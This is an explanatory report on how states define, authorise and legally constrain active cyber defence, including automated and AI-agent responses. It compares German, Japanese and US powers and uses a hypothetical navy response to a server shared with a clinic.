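# Governing automated active cyber defence: authority, human oversight and the protection of civilians

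## What active cyber defence is and how far it is automated

Active cyber defence means taking measures against a specific attack or attacker that go beyond hardening one's own systems. Examples include a company blocking an intruder's traffic and a police force taking over the servers that control a network of hijacked computers. Encrypting files and patching software don't count, because they protect against attackers in general. The measures range from steps that nobody outside the defender's organisation would notice to breaking into computers abroad, and states, armed forces and scholars differ on which of these the term covers. Software already carries out many of the milder measures, and some of it has begun to select which to use.

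### Active and passive

Denning and Strawser (2017), in *Active Cyber Defense*, adapted the US military's definition of active air and missile defence by replacing "air and missile" with "cyber". They define active cyber defence as direct defensive action to "destroy, nullify, or reduce the effectiveness of cyber threats", and passive cyber defence as everything else a defender does to make those threats less effective. In air defence, a Patriot battery that shoots down a missile is active, while stealth technology that hides an aircraft from radar is passive.

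The distinction between passive and active defence can separate ordinary security tools that are very similar. Encryption is passive, and so is a login page that only refuses a wrong password. A page that locks the account after three wrong tries has an active element, because it acts against the particular intruder. A firewall rule that closes an unused port is passive, but the same kind of rule is part of an active defence if an intrusion prevention system (software that detects hostile traffic and reacts to it) writes it to stop an attack. Denning and Strawser also count honeypots, decoy systems that lure attackers in so that defenders can watch them, as active.

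Other writers define active cyber defence differently. Herpig (2021), in *Active Cyber Defense Operations*, limits it to technical measures that a government carries out or mandates against a specific, ongoing malicious operation or campaign. The measures must aim to neutralise the operation or campaign, reduce its impact or identify by technical means who is behind it. His definition excludes firewalls, malware detection, sharing threat data with security vendors and honeypots that only gather intelligence, but includes a government order to internet providers to reroute malicious traffic.

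"Responsive cyber defence" is narrower still. Brangetto, Minárik and Stinissen, three researchers at NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, proposed the term in the NATO Legal Gazette's *Legal Issues Related to Cyber* (2014). It covers only measures directed at the system an ongoing attack comes from, or at third-party systems involved in the attack, so blocking an intruder at one's own boundary would not qualify. The US Defense Department's 2011 definition of active cyber defence, which the three quote, is broader. It includes discovering and mitigating vulnerabilities as well as threats, and Denning and Strawser would class much of that as passive defence.

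Official usage in Europe is no more consistent. In a 2022 policy paper, the European Union called on member states to invest in "active defence capabilities" without defining the phrase. For EU Cyber Direct's *Defining 'Active Defence' in Cyberspace* (2026), Andrea Calderaro and Marius Houwen examined how the published strategies, doctrines and statutes of all 27 member states use the term. They found many definitions, each authoritative in its own setting, but no shared one. The states also assign the task to different institutions. But every state that has published a position accepts that international law applies, while the views of any that have not can't be counted either way. Calderaro and Houwen conclude that the real differences are in legal architecture rather than vocabulary, and they recommend a few shared reference points instead of uniform capabilities. Readers can therefore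 infer little about what a state's agencies may do from the word "active" in its strategy, and need to look at the individual measure.

### Retaliation and offence

Defence differs from retaliation in its purpose. Denning and Strawser class an operation that mainly harms the source of a past attack as offensive, regardless of what its planners call it. They draw on the ethics of self-defence, which allows someone under unjust attack to harm the attacker if the harm is necessary to block the attack and proportionate to what it prevents. On this view, harm that does not block an attack is punishment. Herpig also classes operations aimed at punishment or retribution as offensive, but on more practical grounds, because he sees no evidence that either contributes directly to defending against an attack under way.

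The definitions also leave more room on timing than they first seem to. In the NATO Legal Gazette article, an attack remains "ongoing" as long as the attacker keeps a certain level of control over the defender's system, so malware that has sat quietly on a server for a year would still justify a response. Herpig allows action between operations of the same campaign. He describes taking down the servers that command a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) as neither entirely before nor entirely after the event, because it responds to what the botnet has already done and prevents further activity.

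Denning and Strawser use "preemptive" for neutralising a source that attackers are already using, whereas Brangetto and his co-authors use "pre-emptive" for action before any attack has begun, which they exclude from responsive cyber defence. The two texts could therefore approve the same botnet takedown while appearing to contradict each other.

An operation's tools do not determine whether it is defensive either. Herpig treats active cyber defence as strategically defensive, but he grants that it may use intrusive tools that also serve offensive operations, and that the two are hard to separate in practice. "Hacking back" can be active defence when it means breaking into an attacker's machine to stop a theft in progress, but breaking in a month later to wipe the machine is retaliation. Roussey (2026), in *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations*,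 argues that the global community should not allow private hack-backs at all. Denning and Strawser would also leave such operations to governments, because victims seldom need to enter an attacker's system for defence alone. They argue that victims can usually stop an attack by blocking packets, removing malware and fixing vulnerabilities, and that entering the attacker's system mostly adds the chance to identify the attacker.

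### Four dimensions of a response

Denning and Strawser sort active defences by scope of effects, degree of cooperation, type of effect and degree of automation, and examine two cases.

In April 2011 the FBI, the US Justice Department and a nonprofit, the Internet Systems Consortium, acted against Coreflood, a botnet of more than two million computers that criminals used to steal passwords and money. A federal court order let the Consortium replace the botnet's command servers with its own. When an infected computer connected to get instructions, the new server sent the malware a command to stop. The malware restarted after each reboot, connected again and received the same command.

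The other case comes from Georgia, where in 2011 officials found malware on three to four hundred computers in key government agencies, searching for documents that mentioned NATO or the United States. They blocked its connections to the server that collected the stolen files and cleaned the machines. The hacker came back with a malicious email attachment, so the officials deliberately let him infect one computer and left a file on it called "Georgian-NATO Agreement" that contained their own spyware. When he downloaded the file, the spyware switched on his webcam, and the government later posted the pictures.

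**Scope of effects.** A defence is internal if its effects stay on the organisation's own network and external if they reach outside it. The Coreflood takedown was mostly external. The Georgian response was mostly internal until the spyware reached the hacker's computer.

**Degree of cooperation.** A defence is cooperative if the owner of the affected network knows of it and consents. Stopping the Coreflood malware was noncooperative because nobody asked the owners of the infected machines first, even though a court order authorised it and almost any owner would have agreed. Herpig also holds that likely approval is not consent. Much of the ethical difficulty arises in this dimension because most attacks pass through other victims' machines, so a response aimed at the apparent source may affect an innocent person.

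**Type of effect.** Sharing passes threat information to others, as the FBI did when it gave internet providers the addresses of infected computers. Collecting gathers more information about the threat, as the webcam spyware did. Blocking stops hostile activity. Preemption, in the sense above, disables a source of attack.

**Degree of automation.** A defence is automatic if it needs no human intervention, and manual if people must act at key steps. Most operations mix the two. In the Coreflood operation, people analysed the code, obtained the order and swapped the servers, and the stop commands then went out automatically.

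The scheme barely covers whether a defender can undo a step or whose territory it happens on. Herpig adds both criteria. He asks whether an effect is reversible, which allows damage control when something goes wrong, and whether it is intrusive, meaning that it interferes with the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. He also sorts targets by country. Blue space is the defending government's own jurisdiction, green space an ally's, red space the country where the attack originates, and gray space anywhere else. These categories do not depend on who owns the system, so a hijacked home computer in the attacker's country is in red space although its owner is innocent. It is therefore worth asking separately whether a system belongs to the defender, the adversary or an uninvolved third party.

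### From playbooks to systems that choose

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) distinguishes three levels according to where the authority to decide lies. Asking only whether a human has to step in is rather coarse, because it groups software that follows a fixed rule with software that makes its own decisions.

- **Fixed playbooks.** People write down in advance that if a certain condition holds, the software takes a certain action. Each action is a predefined response, and the real decision happened when somebody wrote the playbook. Such systems are automated but not autonomous.
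- **Adaptive response within limits.** The software weighs context before it acts. In an electricity grid it might score an anomaly and, above a set threshold, cut off a network segment or block an outside source. Under current practice it may not alter the logic of the relays that protect the grid, or operate physical switches, unless a human authorises it.
- **Systems that choose among responses.** People approve the design and its constraints beforehand, and nobody approves the individual action. The system decides for itself whether to isolate, reroute, block or deceive, then adjusts its later assessments in light of the outcome. Such systems are autonomous.

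Suppose a playbook, an adaptive system and an autonomous system each respond to the same infected machine. The playbook disconnects it every time. The adaptive system disconnects it if the evidence passes the threshold, and may also disconnect neighbouring machines. The autonomous system may leave the machine connected and feed the intruder false data. All three can act before a person could approve anything, so speed does not distinguish them.

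Security teams routinely run playbooks on security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms. In *Automated Cyber Defence*, Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023) described the automation of that time as fixed-purpose and hard-coded, with decision-making agents still a subject for research. By July 2026 this had changed somewhat. Yazdinejad and colleagues found that adaptive elements were entering operational systems gradually and under tight constraints, but judged fully autonomous defence to be largely conceptual or at an early stage.

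That judgement may soon be out of date, and one commercial product already fits it poorly. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes IBM's ATOM platform, which divides incident response among software agents for investigation, threat hunting, identity management and vulnerability analysis, and resolves many incidents within seconds. A playbook can also finish in seconds, so speed alone does not show how much the agents choose. According to the survey, effective deployment depends on bounded autonomy, and autonomous incident response has no formal safety guarantees when conditions differ from those it was built for or when an adversary tries to manipulate it.

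Research systems go further. *COHORT* (2026) sorts defensive agents into four kinds: scripted agents; planners that reason over a model of the network; agents that learn by trial and error, which tend to be opaque and hard to move to a new network; and agents built on large language models, which can explain what they do. A language-model agent described in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) turns system logs directly into a sequence of response actions. Its developers train the model on past incident logs paired with response plans. The agent also predicts which alerts should come next. If the real alerts differ, it corrects its picture of the network and replaces the plan.

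*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) divides incident response between a planner and language-model agents. The planner looks ahead and decides which damaged components to repair first, then the agents propose the repairs and write the commands. The paper tests this on a 33-component copy of a company network under three multi-stage attacks. That network is far smaller than a navy's supply system, and a testbed has no outside customers to harm.

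Nearly all of this software, deployed or experimental, works on the defender's own network. The well-known operations on other people's machines, such as Coreflood, required human planning and usually a court's approval. That division may not last, because officials are pressing for faster responses. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had issued guidance to that effect. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more reserved. Its *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can, but that they could do much to make agentic defence work.

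### The navy, the rented server and the clinic

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A navy runs a supply network that orders fuel and spare parts for its ships, and an intruder has infected one machine on it. The infected machine sends stolen data to a server and receives commands from it. The intruder rents this server from a hosting company in a country uninvolved in the dispute, and the same server runs a local clinic's appointment system. At first, the navy sees the server's internet address and the hostile traffic but doesn't know about the clinic.

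Five responses are open to it.

| Response | Whose system it touches | Can the navy undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block the traffic | Its own | Yes, by deleting the rule |
| 2. Isolate the infected machine | Its own | Yes, by reconnecting the machine, though late orders stay late |
| 3. Have internet providers redirect the traffic | Third parties': the providers' networks, and anyone whose traffic they divert | Yes, once the providers restore the route, though messages lost meanwhile may be gone |
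| 4. Enter the server and delete the malware | A third party's: the hosting company's server | Partly; it can restore files it copied first, but it cannot undo the entry |
| 5. Disable the server | Third parties': the hosting company's server and the clinic's appointment system | Depends on the method; a shutdown is reversible, wiped disks may not be |

All five are aimed at a specific attack, so they all count as active cyber defence in the broad sense. The narrower idea of responsive cyber defence excludes blocking at the navy's own boundary and isolating its own machine.

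The server is hard to classify because the intruder pays for and controls part of it, but the hosting company owns it and the clinic depends on it. It is best treated as a third party's system that an adversary is using. Under Herpig's classification, it is in gray space, where he would have a government act only after exhausting its options at home, in the attacker's country and, with consent, in allied countries. In a 2023 policy brief, interface, the think tank that published his paper, similarly advised governments to concentrate on their own jurisdictions and try to stay out of those of uninvolved third parties.

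That advice favours blocking and isolation. These may well end the theft, but they leave the server running. The intruder can use it against somebody else, or rent another and return, which is the case for going further.

How much redirection affects civilians depends largely on which providers do it. If only providers in the navy's own country divert traffic bound for the server, patients booking from the clinic's country will probably notice nothing. If providers close to the server divert everything sent to its address, neither the stolen data nor the clinic's bookings will reach it. Filtering out only the hostile traffic would spare the clinic, provided someone can tell that traffic from the bookings.

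Deleting the malware may be more precise than disabling the server, but it requires breaking in, and deletion can go wrong. The US government left the Coreflood code in place on infected machines partly because removing it might have damaged them. In 2021 the FBI did delete intruders' backdoors from hundreds of unpatched mail servers, but it had a warrant and the servers were in the United States, advantages the navy does not have.

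Disabling the server will certainly stop the clinic's bookings. The navy may be able to switch the server back on an hour later, but that won't restore an appointment a patient has already missed. Denning and Strawser accept that temporary harm to an innocent person's computer can sometimes be justified. They add that the action may not be permissible if a defender can't reasonably estimate the scope of its effects, and a navy that has not yet noticed the clinic can't make that estimate.

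A duty officer can presumably isolate a navy computer at three in the morning. It is much less clear who may permit the navy to enter a machine in a foreign country, or whether anyone may authorise software in advance to enter servers nobody has yet identified. If someone may, the permission needs limits that the software can apply, specifying which addresses it may enter, what it may do there, for how long, and what it must check before it acts. If the clinic's system goes down anyway, someone has to answer to its patients, whether the officer, the commander who approved the rule, the company that built the software or the state.

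## Who may authorise a defensive action beyond one's own network

Legislators who let an agency act outside its own network decide which agency may act, what danger must exist before it does, who must approve the action, and what happens when there is no time to ask. The navy's duty officer needs all four answers before anyone acts against the rented server, and so would anyone who wanted software to act in the officer's place.

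Germany and Japan have recently set out in statute who may authorise defensive action beyond one's own network. Germany's parliament passed two laws on consecutive days in November 2026, and Japan's powers to enter other people's computers took effect on 1 October. In August, the United States instead issued a presidential memorandum that brings in private companies. The German and Japanese rules are mostly written on the assumption that a person decides about each target, although Germany's rules on redirecting traffic are close to an exception.

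### Germany's police and cybersecurity agency

The Bundestag passed the cybersecurity law on 12 November, the date announced in Hausding's *Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026). The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, approved it on 20 November, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026). It takes effect the day after its promulgation. The rules come from the bill that the federal government sent to parliament in June, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (Bundesregierung, 2026), though lawmakers may have changed details before the vote.

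Three German agencies get new powers. The BSI, the cybersecurity agency, gives orders to companies. The BKA, the federal criminal police, and the Federal Police, whose duties include guarding borders and railways, may also act themselves. They can forbid someone to operate a computer that an attack comes from. They can redirect, restrict or block its traffic, and record what they redirect. They can also read, delete or alter data on the computer, if necessary by breaking into it without telling the owner. They can do this only to data that belongs to the attack, meaning malware, its control files and traces, and any files the attackers stole.

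The government's notes to the bill give examples. Police might take over a botnet's command server and send the infected machines the malware's built-in uninstall command. If there is none, they could send an "update" that makes the machines report to the police instead. They could also install missing security patches on internet-connected devices to stop those devices from flooding a target with traffic.

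Averting dangers remains mostly a job for the police of Germany's sixteen states. The BKA steps in if a serious danger can only be averted together with other countries' authorities, if an attack threatens the functioning of a federal authority, or if the attack or the response could affect Germany's foreign relations or defence. The government intended the last condition mainly for operations launched from Germany against machines abroad, because only the federal level can weigh their diplomatic consequences. The Federal Police act within their existing tasks, so they might defend the computers that control trains or check passports.

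Whoever discovers an attack may not know which of these cases applies. In March, the police union GdP (2026) warned that under an earlier draft it would often be unclear whether an attack fell to the Federal Police, the BKA or a state force. *Grenzen setzen in der Entgrenzung* (Grünewald, 2026) proposes giving the BKA provisional first responsibility, because the constitution separates police work from military defence and attacks in cyberspace blur that line. People can work out who is responsible while they investigate, but responsibility for an automated response must be assigned before the attack starts.

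The threshold for ordinary cases is low. Police may act if a danger exists in the individual case and arises from one of seven computer offences, such as data espionage or computer sabotage. They must consider whether milder means would suffice, but they do not need a judge's approval. The German federal government argues that these measures are meant to stop attacks, whereas surveillance is meant to collect information about people, and that attackers often run servers solely for attacks.

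Stricter rules apply when police enter a private system without consent and in a way that lets them collect data. A system counts as private if somebody uses it as their own for private purposes and its contents could reveal essential parts of that person's life. Police may then act only with a court order and only if there is an urgent danger to something important, such as the security of the state, an institution that the community or its defence depends on, the computers of a large number of people, or somebody's life. The application identifies the connection or device, names the owner if known, and sets out the type, scope and duration of the measure. The order must state when the measure ends.

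If there is no time to get a court order first, a senior official can give the order instead. At the BKA, that is the head of the responsible department or a deputy. The official must then go to the court without delay, and the order lapses unless the court confirms it within three days. This court review works well for an operation that lasts for weeks, but much less well for one that takes ten minutes, because the police may have finished before a judge refuses.

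In a recommendation, committees of the Bundesrat objected that police can ban the operation of a computer or redirect traffic without prior independent review, although both measures affect fundamental rights. The industry association Bitkom considers the intrusion powers hackbacks in practice and warns that police may hit somebody uninvolved because attackers lay false trails. A judge would not necessarily catch such a mistake, since judges depend largely on the technical evidence that police present. But if police have to identify a device and justify their suspicion in writing, somebody at least has to check for such mistakes.

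The BSI acts through companies. It could already order telecoms providers to redirect harmful traffic, and the bill extends this power to cloud services, content delivery networks, data centres and some others. The BSI can also tell domain name registries to point a domain elsewhere. Again, it does not need a judge's approval, but it can act only when there is a substantial danger to a protected interest on a set list, to which the bill adds the armed forces' communications technology.

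Companies that disobey such orders risk fines of up to €500,000. The police can also forbid companies to tell the affected customer. In July the Bundesrat asked for a check on whether the total burden on companies was reasonable, in an opinion the Bundesregierung (2026) passed on to parliament.

The BSI's power to update its orders matters a good deal for automation. An order must identify the source of the trouble, but the BSI may attach a list of domain names or internet addresses and add new addresses if the source later moves.

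### Germany's intelligence services

The Bundestag passed the intelligence law on 13 November by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions. *German parliament passes law giving spy agencies hacking, sabotage powers* (Martin, 2026) reports that the law allows the foreign intelligence service, the BND, to act against threats abroad that it previously only reported on. The BND may hack foreign systems, sabotage adversaries' supply chains and take down servers run by state-backed hackers. Nina Warken, the head of the Chancellery, told lawmakers that the BND would act "when no one else can". The domestic service, the BfV, gets fewer powers, which include blocking or rerouting traffic inside Germany.

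Neither service may take measures intended to endanger a person's life or physical safety. This ban does not cover accidental harm, such as the harm a clinic on a shared server would suffer.

The Independent Control Council oversees both services, and its court-like panel grows from six members to twelve. Martin writes that the council must approve "hacking operations and active measures inside Germany" before they begin. The wording is ambiguous. If "inside Germany" applies only to the active measures, the BND needs approval before it hacks a server anywhere in the world. If it applies to both, the BND might be able to disable a foreign server without the council's approval.

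Martin mentions no exception for emergencies. Under the earlier BND Act, a single member of the council could make a provisional ruling in an urgent case, so a similar arrangement would not be surprising. A person would still have to rule on the request before the operation could go ahead.

### Japan's police and Self-Defense Forces

Japan kept its ban on unauthorised computer access unchanged. As the blogger Jxck (2026) explains in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*, parliament instead specified when the state may do what the ban forbids everyone else to do. The legislation grew out of the December 2022 national security strategy, which called for active cyber defence against serious attacks that fall short of an armed attack.

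Japan's active cyber defence framework has three parts. Operators of critical infrastructure must register equipment and report incidents, and the government shares threat information with them. Police and the Self-Defense Forces may enter attacking servers and neutralise them, for instance by stopping or deleting malware. The government may also analyse communications data to detect attacks, partly without consent, as long as at least one end of the communication is abroad. The first two parts have applied since 1 October 2026, and the third should follow in autumn 2027. For about a year, Japan can therefore act against hostile servers without the monitoring meant to help find them.

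In Japan, the police normally take defensive action against outside servers, including those abroad. The Self-Defense Forces join the police against sophisticated, organised attacks that have a foreign government behind them. The prime minister must order their involvement and can do so in peacetime. The National Cybersecurity Office coordinates the police and the Self-Defense Forces.

Japan models police cyber operations on "immediate enforcement", the power that lets an officer disarm somebody waving a knife, or enter a house after hearing screams, without prior notice or a warrant. The amended police act allows an operation only when the need is urgent and inaction threatens serious harm to life, body or property. Only trained specialists may carry it out, and they need the approval of the independent Cyber Communications Information Oversight Commission. If the server is abroad, the police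 must also consult the foreign minister.

In an emergency, Japanese police can act without the commission's advance approval and inform it afterwards. Jxck concludes that they have considerable discretion. Urgency is both a condition for acting at all and a reason for skipping approval, so advance approval could become rare unless officers apply a stricter test before skipping it. German police who act without a judge's prior approval must get the order confirmed within three days or it lapses, whereas Japanese police, on Jxck's account, only have to give notice.

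Victims cannot commission an operation. The internet company GMO asked for active cyber defence after an attack on its desktop cloud service in October. According to Jxck, the company misunderstood the law. A company reports the crime, and the police decide how to respond, just as they would decide whether to search a house or set up a roadblock.

The German police and BSI powers compare with the Japanese ones as follows.

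| Power | Who acts | Trigger | Who approves | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting traffic (Germany) | BSI, BKA or Federal Police, usually through providers | Substantial danger for the BSI, danger in the individual case for the police | Nobody outside the agency | Same procedure |
| Entering a system that is not private (Germany) | BKA or Federal Police | Danger in the individual case | Nobody outside the agency | Same procedure |
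| Entering a private system and collecting data without consent (Germany) | BKA or Federal Police | Urgent danger to an important interest | A court | A senior official orders it, and the court must confirm within three days |
| Access and neutralisation (Japan) | Police, joined by the Self-Defense Forces on the prime minister's order | Urgent need to prevent serious harm | The independent commission | Notice to the commission afterwards |

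### American companies under federal authority

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum titled "Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime". According to *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026), it directs the creation of a programme to authorise vetted private companies to carry out surveillance and disruption operations under federal supervision.

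A memorandum cannot repeal the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to computers a crime but exempts the lawfully authorised activity of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The programme probably has to bring companies under that exemption by treating their work as an agency's own. If so, the companies' legal protection also depends on supervision, and a company that went beyond its instructions would risk losing the exemption and being prosecuted under the Act.

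Companies and nonprofits have worked under state authority before. In the Coreflood case, the Internet Systems Consortium ran the replacement servers under a court order, and since 2010 Microsoft has repeatedly obtained civil court orders to seize the domains that botnets use. A judge approved these plans beforehand, and much of the work took place on infrastructure in the United States. The memorandum is aimed at transnational crime, so the targets will often be abroad.

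Congress has considered a looser arrangement. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have let victims leave their own networks to identify or disrupt an attacker after notifying the FBI, but it never became law. It would have left the decision with the victim, who is usually angry and has seen only part of the attack. Under a federal programme, an official can at least compare one company's target with what other agencies know, or notice that the target is part of another investigation.

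The best argument for such a programme is capacity. Security firms and cloud providers watch the networks that criminals use and employ many of the people who know how to dismantle a botnet. They may also see an operation before any agency does. Many of the criminals live in countries that will not arrest them, so disruption may be the only effective response. Germany's plans give an idea of how many officials a government would need to do this work itself. The government wants 264 additional posts at the BKA and estimates that reading, deleting and altering data on attackers' and victims' systems alone will take the equivalent of 70 full-time staff.

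France has long opposed private hack-backs, so Roussey's argument that nobody should allow them has official backing. Supporters of the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which President Macron launched in 2018 and the United States joined in 2021, are expected to prevent them. But the text refers to companies that hack back for their own purposes or for those of other non-state actors. The US government can therefore argue that it doesn't cover a company working for a state.

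That distinction is reasonable, but prosecutors in the country where the server is located don't have to recognise an American permission. They could charge a company's employees for an operation that was legal in the United States. Separately, a state may be responsible under international law for what companies do on its instructions.

Bitkom's worry about false trails also applies to companies hired to disrupt servers, probably more strongly than to police. A police officer loses little by calling off a doubtful operation, but a company that earns its fee by disrupting servers has a reason to overlook the doubt. Paying companies for their time rather than for results would help, as would having officials check the evidence against each target.

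Such checks also determine how much the programme resembles the German and Japanese systems. A company mostly supplies skilled staff if an official approves every operation. But a company that officials license for a year to pursue ransomware groups chooses the targets itself, and could leave some of those choices to its software.

### Whether a machine could get permission in advance

A licence like that would be a standing authorisation, which is permission given in advance for a class of actions. Without one, software may carry out a decision quickly but must wait for a person to make it. The emergency exceptions in Germany and Japan let police act before the judge or the commission has ruled, but the software must still wait for an official to decide.

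The answer is clearest for private systems in Germany, where the court order identifies one device and sets an end date. A court therefore cannot issue the order until the device has been found. Software could then enter the device within seconds, but it could not choose which device to enter.

For other systems, German police need no outside approval, and the provisions on entering them do not expressly require a human decision each time. The BKA could try to write an internal rule that lets software enter a server whenever certain conditions hold. Each entry would still require a danger in the individual case, and a person or the software would have to assess that danger and consider milder means.

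Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows fully automated official decisions only if a statute permits them and they leave no room for discretion or assessment. Nearly all the new powers involve discretion, so software should not be able to ban a server or issue a redirection order by itself. The widest gap in the German rules is probably that the section may not cover the intrusion, because breaking into a computer is an act rather than a formal decision addressed to somebody.

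The German federal government does not seem to expect police to use that gap for very fast operations. Its cost estimate assumes about forty Federal Police cases a year in which a company has to help, at around 100 working hours per case. In its notes, it says that immediate shutdowns are often technically impossible, or that police cannot foresee the consequences because they know too little about the attackers' systems. It does expect police, as a rule, to reverse their changes to a system automatically afterwards.

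The BSI's address list comes closest to a standing authorisation. An official decides once that a particular source is dangerous and that providers must redirect its traffic. After that, a program could propose new addresses as the attacker moves, and the providers' equipment could apply them within minutes. The official still chooses the attacker and the response, but the program can get an address wrong and cause an innocent person to lose their connection. It is also unsettled whether each new address counts as a fresh decision under section 35a. If it does, an official has to confirm every one, which would make the process much slower.

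Martin reports that Germany's intelligence services also gain a legal basis for analysing large datasets with AI. That permits software to find a target, but not to attack it. The Independent Control Council could perhaps approve a whole campaign against one hacking group and leave the choice of servers open. Whether it may do so depends on how specific the services' applications must be, which Martin does not say.

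In Japan the power belongs to trained officers, and immediate enforcement depends on one of them recognising a danger. The emergency exception removes the wait for the commission's approval, but an officer would still have to find that the case is urgent. Automating the process by invoking the exception every time would also make it the normal procedure. The prime minister's order to the Self-Defense Forces is broader because it starts an operation rather than a single intrusion, but the forces still follow the police act's procedure, including the commission's approval.

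American courts already authorise operations on whole classes of machines. Since 2016 a federal rule has allowed one judge to issue a warrant for remote access to infected computers in many districts at once. In the operation against Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, US authorities used this sort of court approval to remotely delete malware from infected routers that belonged to ordinary people. Jxck counts the operation among the cases that made Japan want similar powers. A judge approving such an operation does not need to know who owns each router, because software can identify the routers by their infection and remove the malware. This is a standing authorisation only in a limited sense, since it covers one kind of malware and a tested set of commands, expires after a short time, and does not reach machines abroad.

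The US armed forces have had more freedom to act. According to the Pentagon's general counsel in 2020, a classified 2018 presidential memorandum let the president delegate well-defined authority for time-sensitive cyber operations to the defense secretary. Such a delegation permits a class of operations in advance, but it gives that permission to a person. How far down the chain of command the authority can be delegated, and whether it could be delegated to software, is not public.

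### Redirecting, entering or disabling the clinic's server

Which country the navy belongs to determines whether it may have the rented server's traffic redirected, enter the server or disable it (responses 3 to 5).

The German navy would have to ask the police or the BSI to act outside its own network, because the cybersecurity law leaves defence to the armed forces but gives its new powers to those two bodies. Redirecting the intruder's traffic is the easy part. The BSI can order providers in Germany to do it, and if the intruder rents another server, it can add the new address to the list. The first order takes an official some time, but the updates could be quick. A German order does not bind providers near the server, so the clinic's local patients should not be affected.

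The BKA would be responsible for entering the server, because the attack concerns defence and the machine is abroad. It would need a court order only if the server were private, which it probably isn't, because a hosting company owns it and the clinic uses it for business. The BKA could therefore enter a machine holding patients' appointments on its own authority, but would need a court order to enter an attacker's laptop that also held his family photographs. The patients' privacy may matter as much as the attacker's, but the definition of a private device depends on who uses it as their own.

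Once inside, the BKA must limit itself as far as possible to data that belong to the attack. The law allows unavoidable effects on third parties, but an effect on the clinic is hard to call unavoidable if nobody checked whether anyone else was using the server.

Disabling the server is harder to justify. A German ban on operating it would not bind a hosting company abroad in practice, so the BKA would have to break in. The government's notes mention switching off attackers' systems, but deleting the malware would be milder, and wiping the disks would destroy the clinic's unrelated files. If the intruder works for a foreign state, the BND might take over and could then shut the server down, possibly after asking the Independent Control Council. Warken's example of such an intruder was a state hacking group that steals data from critical infrastructure companies.

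A Japanese navy could do more itself. The amended Self-Defense Forces Act lets personnel who guard the forces' own computers take neutralisation measures, under conditions like those for the police. The legislation was made for entering the server and deleting the malware, as long as the theft threatens serious harm and either the commission approves or the case is too urgent to wait. An older rule in the police act, which limits officers to the minimum necessary, would be an obstacle to disabling the server. Redirecting traffic is the mildest of the three measures, but none of the three parts of the legislation that Jxck describes obliges providers to do it, so Japan has a clearer procedure for breaking into the server than for steering traffic away from it.

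An American navy could work with prosecutors to get a court order covering domestic providers, as the FBI did against Coreflood. The warrant rule that helped against Volt Typhoon would not cover a server abroad. Entering or disabling that server would require a military order, though a company working under the August programme might be able to do it if the intruder turned out to be a criminal who sells what he steals.

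In all three countries, whoever approves the operation can consider the clinic only if someone has told them about it. An application based on what the navy has seen so far would describe the machine as an attacker's server, and a judge or commission would have little reason to doubt that description.

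## What international law allows when a response reaches another state

A German statute can protect a BKA officer from prosecution in Germany, but it doesn't bind the country where the server is located. That country may object that the operation violated its sovereignty, intervened in its affairs or used force against it. The state that acted must then show that the country consented, or that the operation was a lawful countermeasure, an act of necessity or self-defence.

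Blocking traffic or isolating a machine on one's own network raises no objection under international law because the effects stay within the defender's own state, but legal difficulties arise when a response changes something on a computer abroad. During an armed conflict, international humanitarian law further limits what forces may attack.

### Sovereignty, intervention and force

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its own territory, including the computers there. States disagree on whether a remote cyber operation can be unlawful just because it violates sovereignty, or only if it also amounts to intervention or force. Britain takes the second view. Jeremy Wright, then its attorney general, said in 2018 that he could not derive a specific rule for cyber activity from the general principle of sovereignty. If he is right, an agency may break into a foreign server and delete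 files without violating international law, as long as it neither coerces the other state nor uses force.

Most states that have taken a position disagree with Britain and treat sovereignty as a rule in its own right. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) lists France, Germany, the Netherlands, Iran and New Zealand among them. The US Defense Department leaned towards the British view in a 2017 memorandum, but the United States has since moved away from it. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (Schmitt, 2020) also considers sovereignty a rule. Schmitt directed the project behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding account by international experts of how the law applies to cyber operations.

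Supporters of the rule disagree about when an operation breaks it. An operation does so if it causes more than trivial physical damage or injury. According to Schmitt, the prevailing view also covers a permanent loss of function, or damage that forces the owner to replace parts, as the oil company Saudi Aramco had to after an attack on 35,000 computers in 2012. Supporters agree less about operations with lesser effects. The French and Iranian positions suggest that any unauthorised entry is a violation, whereas New Zealand says that not every intrusion is one.

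A state can also violate another state's sovereignty without damaging anything, by interfering with that state's governmental functions or performing them in its place. Schmitt's examples of these functions include elections, tax collection and law enforcement. He concludes that a state would violate sovereignty if its police used a tool that detects crime and then enters the criminals' computers in another state without that state's consent.

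That is awkward for Germany and Japan, which give many of their new powers over foreign servers to the police. Germany's BKA could argue that it deletes malware to avert a danger, not to prosecute anyone. But the host state can reply that averting dangers on its territory is the job of its own police.

The rule against intervention is narrower, prohibiting a state only from coercing another state over a matter which that state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts defined coercion as an act designed to force a state to act, or refrain from acting, against its will. A minority thought it enough to deprive the state of control over the matter.

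Active defence seldom meets either definition. According to Schmitt, this is because international law already governs what a state does to computers in other countries, so a state forced to stop an attack loses no choice that the rule protects.

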